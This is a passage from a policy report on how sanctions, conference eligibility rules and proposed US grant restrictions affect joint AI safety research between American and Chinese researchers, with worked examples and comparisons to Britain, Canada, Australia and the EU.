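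Even for organisations on the SDN List, the law is unsettled. Peer review gives an author expert advice, which looks like a service. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the exemption protects finished works better than help in producing them. No court has decided whether peer review is exempt.

OFAC has dealt with similar questions twice. In 2004 it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. It then allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but substantially rewriting a paper or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party could still count as a prohibited service. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that a sanctioned person could speak at a public conference if, among other conditions, no money changed hands and the organisers gave no technical help. Neither decision directly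 covers a paper from a company on the SDN List, but by analogy with the 2004 decision, NeurIPS may be stricter than it needs to be in treating all peer review of such papers as prohibited.

The 2004 position also matters for joint papers. If co-authorship can itself be a prohibited service, an American who writes a paper with an employee of an SDN-listed company may break the law before NeurIPS receives it. The current rule therefore probably stops few joint papers that would otherwise have been legal. The first wording would have stopped many more, because Americans may legally write openly published papers with researchers at Huawei or SenseTime.

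The current rule could still exclude more people than it seems to. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* also excludes anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN", but doesn't define affiliation. A professor at an unlisted university who advises an SDN-listed company one day a week might be ineligible. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury, so authors may not want to rely on its exact wording.

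### One author at SenseTime

Suppose a doctoral student at Berkeley, a professor at Tsinghua and an engineer at SenseTime write a paper on attacks that make a model ignore its safety training. The engineer runs the tests on a SenseTime model that outsiders can't use.

Reviewers would not have seen the authors' names, but the organisers would have known about SenseTime. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) requires every author to keep an up-to-date profile that lists all affiliations, including part-time consulting. An author with an outdated profile risks having the paper rejected without review. The engineer could not have avoided the rule by printing only a university address on the paper.

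The first wording barred papers "from" sanctioned institutions and did not mention mixed teams. The Wire China reads it as covering the institutions' collaborators, which is probably the only workable reading, since a conference can't review only some co-authors' contributions to a paper. The Berkeley student would have lost a NeurIPS publication because of a colleague's employer, even though American law allowed the research.

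The team would have had three main options:

- Remove the engineer before the deadline of 6 May. NeurIPS doesn't allow changes to the list of authors after that date, and leaving out someone who did much of the work would be dishonest in any case. A database would still count the paper as joint because of the Tsinghua professor. If the engineer had been the only author in China, it would count as American.
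- Submit to another conference. ICML's deadline had passed in January. Both ICML and ICLR are also run by American non-profits, so the team would have had to check whether their lawyers took the same view. The NeurIPS count would lose a joint paper, but the total would not.
- Post the paper online without peer review. It would still appear in databases that include preprints, but it would help the student less in the search for a job.

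A fourth option for anyone planning a new project would have been to avoid partners at Chinese companies. This could have done the most harm to safety research, because companies control many of the models that researchers want to test. It would also have been the hardest to see in the data, which would have no record of joint projects that never started.

### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The IEEE, a US-based engineering society that publishes many computing journals, made a similar reversal in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. The CCF protested then too. The IEEE dropped the restriction after the Commerce Department clarified that export rules did not cover peer review.

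Because reviewers read other people's unpublished work, the IEEE feared that using reviewers from Huawei would export technology to the company. NeurIPS was concerned instead about providing a service to authors. The IEEE's limit therefore did not apply to papers by Huawei authors, including joint ones, whereas the first NeurIPS wording would have excluded them.

The blog analysis argues that the 2026 solution is more fragile than the 2019 one, because a government department settled the question in 2019, whereas NeurIPS relied on its own reading of the law in 2026. This is only partly convincing, because nothing had prohibited NeurIPS from accepting Huawei's papers, so it did not need OFAC's permission. A change in government policy is a bigger risk. If the Treasury moved Huawei or SenseTime to the SDN List, the current rule would require NeurIPS to exclude that company.

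### Chinese participation in NeurIPS 2026

The boycott continued after the apology. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its measures in place. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role in the review process, told the magazine that many of his peers had decided not to submit because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

CAST's measures were narrower than some reports suggested. They covered its own travel grants and project applications, and CAST would still recognise a NeurIPS paper's academic influence if a Chinese national society evaluated the paper. But they could easily cause disagreement within a joint team, because a Chinese co-author may lose credit at home for submitting to NeurIPS while the American co-authors lose nothing. Another researcher in China told The Wire China he found the decision difficult, partly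 because his collaborators worked in different places and faced different constraints.

The CCF does not seem to have carried out its threat. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University page based on the federation's list, still ranked NeurIPS in the top category in June, though this is indirect evidence because the page could have been out of date. Even a demotion might have had little effect. The federation did demote IJCAI, another large AI conference, and Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to it than anyone else in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending.

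NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. No country breakdown of submissions, attendance or joint papers appears to have been published by 7 December. In 2025, the usual baseline, the conference received 21,575 valid submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and drew roughly 25,000 people. Attendance will be hard to compare because the main site moved from California to Australia. Chinese researchers who could not get American visas may have found it easier to attend, which could hide the effect of a boycott.

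The evidence so far points to continued Chinese involvement. At the end of November, the NeurIPS organising committee still included Yisen Wang of Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney. He would be the first person from a mainland university or research institute to do so at the main site, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易. Workshop proposals rose to 477, well above the 2025 number, but NeurIPS (2026) does not break them down by country.

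网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists a joint US–China paper, by researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California, among the runners-up for best paper. The paper is about the theory of data compression and prediction, not safety. None of the four winning papers has an author at a mainland institution, but this is weak evidence of a boycott. If two in five papers had such an author, four winners without one would occur by chance about one time in eight.

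A full count may not settle the question either. Authors had only 40 days between the reversal and the submission deadline, so most of their projects must already have been under way. A fall in joint papers at NeurIPS 2026 would therefore mostly show that teams had chosen another conference, not that they had stopped working together. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether joint papers rose at other leading conferences over the following year.

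The fall would also have to be large for chance to be an unlikely explanation. There were 141 joint papers in 2025, and if the conference stayed the same size, the number would have to drop to about 110. Safety papers are a small part of that total, so a count of joint safety papers at NeurIPS would show little unless they almost disappeared.

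## Limits on federally funded work with Chinese partners

American researchers with federal grants may still write safety papers with most Chinese colleagues if they report their foreign posts and funding. Several proposals from 2026 would replace much of these disclosure rules with bans. One, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, would stop grant money from supporting any paper with a co-author at a listed Chinese university, with no exemption for safety research. None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026, but some universities had already cut ties under pressure from the Pentagon.

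### What grant holders must already do

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, requires agencies to collect the same information from every applicant about all posts and affiliations, paid or unpaid, and all research support, including help in kind such as laboratory space. It doesn't restrict whom a scientist may work with. A professor who spends a month each summer at a Chinese university must report the appointment even if it is unpaid, but writing a paper with someone there is neither a post nor research support. The National Science Foundation (NSF) does ask applicants to list recent co-authors, mainly to avoid choosing them as reviewers.

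The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 excludes members of malign foreign talent programmes from federal awards. It defines these as programmes in which China, Russia, Iran or North Korea rewards a researcher for things like passing on unpublished work without permission, recruiting colleagues or hiding the arrangement. According to George Washington University's *OVPR Research Updates*, lead researchers on NSF awards made since 20 May 2024 must certify every year that they belong to no such programme. Under the act, publishing uncontrolled results and joining open international projects don't count as malign, unless an institution or talent programme on the Pentagon's 1286 list funds, organises or manages the activity.

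Agencies review individual projects for risk. NSF looks for current posts at listed institutions, undisclosed ties and possible military uses, while the Pentagon rates applicants on similar factors. A reviewer who finds a problem can reject the project or ask for a change, such as having a professor give up a summer post.

Some agencies have recently gone beyond requiring disclosure, without any new law. Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026) reports that units of the NIH were privately telling grant holders to ask permission before publishing with any co-author at an institution abroad, even when the team did all its research on American soil. NASA, which has been unable to fund bilateral work with China since 2011, reportedly told some grant holders that their papers with China-based co-authors may have broken its rules. Neither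 agency funds much AI safety research, but NSF or the Pentagon could take the same approach.

In August 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to complete a 1286-list audit in only two weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). By October, some had cut research ties to comply, Peck reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

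The US–China science agreement dates from 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies, and the State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. Universities never needed the agreement to write papers together, so the narrower scope has little direct effect on joint AI safety papers, but it does rule out one possible source of government funding for them.

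### Three bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest of the three bills, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, in January 2025. It would ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research by Americans in China or in cooperation with a wide range of Chinese organisations. The ban would apply to privately funded research as well as federally funded research.

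According to *ICYMI*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social-science societies, the SAFE Research Act of 2025 would have ended federal funding for researchers and universities that work with "hostile foreign entities". They could not have received funding again until they had gone at least five years without such work. The bill defined affiliation broadly enough to include co-authorship and the supervision of students, so a scientist could have lost a grant on one subject because of an earlier co-authored paper on another.

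The House attached the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence authorisation bill. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025), and Congress left it out of the final law that December.

Its successor, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), restricts how federal money can be used instead of cutting researchers off from it. Nobody working under a federal research award could use its funds to "enter into, support, or carry out" a research collaboration with a listed organisation or anyone associated with one. The act defines collaboration as any activity under the award, including co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students. It covers organisations on at least 11 kinds of government list, including the Entity List, the SDN List and the 1286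 list, and allows for other lists.

This bill covers only activities under a federal award, so a professor could hold an NSF grant for one project and work with a listed university on another, if the second used no federal money. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) overstates the bill's reach by describing it as blocking work with listed organisations for as long as a researcher holds a federal grant.

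| Bill | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hawley's AI decoupling bill | Not law |
| SAFE Research Act | Left out of the fiscal 2026 defence law |
| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Introduced in both chambers in May 2026; not law |

*Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists six Republican co-sponsors for the bill in the House and no Democrats. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

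The annual defence bill is the most likely way for such limits to become law, because Congress passes one every year and members can attach unrelated measures to it. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed this year's version, H.R. 8800, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and last year they dropped the SAFE Research Act at that stage.

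Neither the May 2026 bill nor Hawley's exempts safety research, and published accounts of the SAFE Research Act don't mention an exemption. The May bill lets an agency head grant a waiver if the collaboration would advance national security or is essential to a clearly defined scientific purpose that researchers cannot reasonably achieve without it. The agency must then notify Congress within 30 days and name the person or organisation concerned.

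### One robustness paper under the May 2026 bill

A professor at the University of Michigan, her doctoral student and a researcher at Beihang University develop a method that helps image classifiers recognise road signs in fog. An NSF grant pays the student. Beihang pays its own researcher, and no money crosses the border. The bill would apply as follows:

1. The student's work is part of a federal award, so the bill covers it.
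2. Beihang is on the Entity List, which the bill names.
3. The team shares data and writes a paper together. Both are collaboration under the bill's definition.
4. The grant supports that collaboration by paying the student, so the project is illegal unless NSF grants a waiver.

It makes no difference that the method is harmless or that the team will publish everything. Export rules would usually allow the same project.

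A waiver looks unlikely. Many unlisted universities can test an image classifier in fog, so the professor could hardly argue that the work requires Beihang. She would have a better case if she wanted to study an unreleased model from Zhipu AI, because only the company can provide access. Even then, an agency head might not want to explain the decision to Congress. Zhang cites an analysis of NASA's restrictions that found that having to seek exceptions strongly discourages the agency's leaders from proposing projects with China.

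Small changes to the example would alter the result:

| Change | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|
| A foundation pays for all the American work | Allowed, even if the professor has an NSF grant for something else |
| A foundation pays the student, but the experiments run on a cluster bought with federal money | Unclear |
| The co-author works at an unlisted university and has a visiting post at Beihang | Probably illegal, though the bill doesn't define "associated" |
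| The co-author is the professor's former student, now employed at Beihang | Illegal |
| The Beihang researcher uses the published method and cites the paper | Allowed |

The fourth row may matter most for safety research, since many joint papers probably come from old ties between supervisors and students. The bill doesn't specify whether it would apply to existing grants, and it leaves enforcement to guidance from the White House science office.

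Nobody has counted how many joint safety papers have both federal funding and a listed partner. The earlier estimate of 760 joint safety papers over six years works out to about 127 a year. If 40% of those had federal funding and 30% of the funded papers had a listed partner, the bill would affect about 15 papers a year. Both percentages are invented, but researchers could replace them with real ones because papers usually name their grants in the acknowledgements.

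### Bans that agencies could impose themselves

NSF may adopt a similar rule before Congress does. This matters more for AI than for most fields because NSF pays for a large majority of federally funded basic research in computer science at universities. NSF announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to researchers dated 8 July 2026, that it would ban the use of its money for research with listed organisations or their employees, rather than continue to rely on reducing the risk of each project. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) gives Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China as examples of listed institutions.

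The plan is stricter than the May bill in that it would bar lead researchers from holding a post at a listed organisation, or taking research money from one, at any time during an NSF award, even for unrelated work. It is also vaguer, because the letter bans "collaborating" without saying whether a shared paper counts. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* that universities could face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who obtain federal money by false statements. Universities that have to certify compliance will probably interpret the undefined term broadly.

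NSF tied the ban to its new grant guide and planned to introduce both in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It published a revised draft of the guide on 28 October and took comments until 27 November, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the limits on international work were still only a proposal on 4 December, and weaker than before.

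The White House budget office has proposed a much wider ban. Its draft rule of 29 May would stop federal awards from paying for collaboration with whole countries, including those the government considers foreign adversaries, unless a law or a political appointee allows it. The ban would cover work with any Chinese university, listed or not. In the invented example above, it would affect all of the roughly 50 federally funded joint papers a year instead of 15.

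It would also affect larger groups. Zhang quotes a comment from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, which warns that one researcher from China in an international consortium could force federally funded Americans to leave. The writing team for the International AI Safety Report had one member from a Chinese organisation, so an American using grant money to work on such a report could face the same problem.

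Stand Up for Science also argues that the rule would take federally funded work out of the research exemption from export controls. This is less certain, because the exemption depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish, and a rule about partners doesn't obviously remove that freedom.

The budget office first planned to start applying the rule on 1 October. A stopgap funding law delayed it until December, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. The Senate's draft of that law blocked the rule only through 11 December, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 3, 2026* (2026). The Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found about 88% of them negative. NSF has meanwhile removed language from its own guide that would have followed the budget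 office's proposal, although van Deelen's title, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026), indicates that this may not last.

### Whether joint work should continue

Supporters of the May bill mainly cite concerns about military use and public money. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, says universities must stop working with Chinese researchers on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Robustness research can be dual-use. A method that helps a car read a road sign through fog might also help a drone find a tank. Beihang also has long-standing ties to China's arms industry.

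China's military can read a published paper whoever wrote it, so a ban on co-authorship does little to keep the results from Beihang. But joint projects also pass on know-how that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed or how to make a difficult training run work. The FBI has a related concern about Chinese talent programmes. According to R&D World, it says they let people work part-time for China while keeping their American jobs and their access to unpublished data and methods.

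I think the know-how argument is strong for unreleased frontier models but weak for most university safety papers. Teams often publish their code with the paper, and a fog experiment on public models involves few secrets. The FBI's concern applies most directly to hidden posts and payments, which the disclosure rules already cover, while a co-author's name and university appear on the first page of the paper.

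American researchers also gain know-how from China. In a 2025 letter against the SAFE Research Act, reported by AIP, two associations of American universities argued that the Pentagon's project-by-project reviews allow work that reveals where China is "already leapfrogging the United States". This argument gets stronger as Chinese AI research improves. The associations also noted that agencies were losing many of the staff who carry out research-security policy, which makes careful reviews harder. A blanket ban needs fewer experts, which may be part of its appeal to agencies.

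Other critics focus on the harm to American science. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, warned that overly broad legislation would discourage harmless research and make it harder to out-innovate China. Caroline Wagner, whose co-authorship data appears earlier in this report, called the May bill an attempt to intimidate universities. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes both.

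The same newspaper also objects that Washington created many of the lists for other purposes, such as controlling military supply chains or telecoms equipment, and that the lists don't prohibit civilian research (*NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration*, 2026). Most of them don't prohibit it now, but Congress can attach new conditions to its own grants. The objection is stronger against the choice of lists, because a company that sells risky telephone equipment isn't necessarily a risky partner for a paper on chatbot honesty.

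The disagreement extends beyond Congress. In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* brought together experts who differ on whether US science should become more open or more closed to China.

### Whether joint AI papers are better

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for the benefits of collaboration in AI. The study analysed more than 5 million AI papers and over 350,000 scientists, and matched US–China papers with similar papers that had authors in only one of the two countries. It found that the joint papers had more impact in every period since 2000.

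Matching doesn't fully solve the problem of selection. The best researchers find foreign partners more easily, and their papers would attract many citations anyway. Take an invented field in which papers by leading groups get 20 citations on average and papers by other groups get five, with or without a foreign partner. If leading groups write 60% of joint papers and 20% of the rest, the averages are:

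$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 5 = 14 \qquad\qquad 0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8$$

In this example, joint papers get 75% more citations even though collaboration adds nothing. AlShebli and colleagues can match on variables in their data, but not on how promising an idea looked when the team formed. A joint paper also has readers in both countries who know its authors, which may bring citations without making the research better.

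Studies of collaborations that break down avoid part of this problem by following the same scientists over time. The losses after 2018 among researchers who depended on partners in the other country suggest that at least some of the benefit is real. That wouldn't settle the security question, because even if a joint paper helps both countries, Moolenaar could object to the help that China receives.

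### Which safety topics rivals could share

This objection is weaker when each country gains from the other's progress. If a Chinese company learns how to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, Americans are safer too. But safety research can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful.

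Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation between rivals topic by topic. They ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. They conclude that two areas look suitable.

Verification methods check whether a company or country is keeping a promise about its AI systems. For example, a method might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without revealing the model itself. A rival would learn little about building better AI from such a method. Joint development is especially useful here because neither government is likely to trust a checking device that the other built alone. However, testing the method could expose details of chips or data centres.

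The other area is shared protocols, such as common procedures for reporting accidents or managing a dangerous model. Experts can write these without exchanging models, code or data. Protocols are easier to share than to apply, so a joint protocol may have little effect unless companies adopt it.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities carry more risk, because the test questions may contain sensitive knowledge. A team could reduce the risk by agreeing on a method and letting the researchers in each country write their own secret questions.

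Robustness research is harder to classify. Making vision systems reliable in fog or against misleading stickers has military uses, while defending chatbots against prompts that make them ignore their safety training mostly prevents misuse. Under Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, a joint project on chatbot defences would usually be easier to justify, provided the team carefully handled any new attacks it discovered.

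Proposed American funding rules don't distinguish between research topics. Under the May bill, an NSF grant could not support work on verification with Beihang, but it could support a test of cyberattack skills with an unlisted Chinese university, if export rules allowed it. The bill's waiver offers one way to take the topic into account. The White House science office could state in its guidance that verification research serves a clear national-security purpose, so each agency wouldn't have to argue this again.

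### Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU

Canada's rules are the closest to the American proposals, but they consider both the partner and the topic. Since May 2024, its federal granting agencies have refused to fund any project that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if a researcher on the grant is currently affiliated with or supported by one of about 100 named organisations, most of them Chinese. AI is on the technology list. The Michigan team's project would probably fail this test if the Beihang researcher took part in the funded work.

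| | Main rules for work with Chinese partners | Effect on a joint AI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Security clearance for many foreign researchers in sensitive fields; government power to block some transfers of technology; an official advice team for universities | No general ban |
| Canada | No federal grants for sensitive research by people tied to named organisations | Bars some funded projects |
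| Australia | Universities must report many agreements with foreign state bodies, and the foreign minister can cancel them; permits for sharing controlled technology | No general ban |
| EU | A 2024 recommendation that members assess risks without singling out a country; limits on Chinese participation in parts of the EU research programme | Depends on the member state and funder |

Britain and Australia rely more on advice and case-by-case decisions, although their large cuts to joint funding with China show that governments can reduce collaboration without banning it. Under the present rules, a Chinese safety researcher who loses an American partner because of the May bill could still work with colleagues in London or Melbourne. But if the project also had an American co-author paid by a federal grant, the American would have to leave or find other funding.
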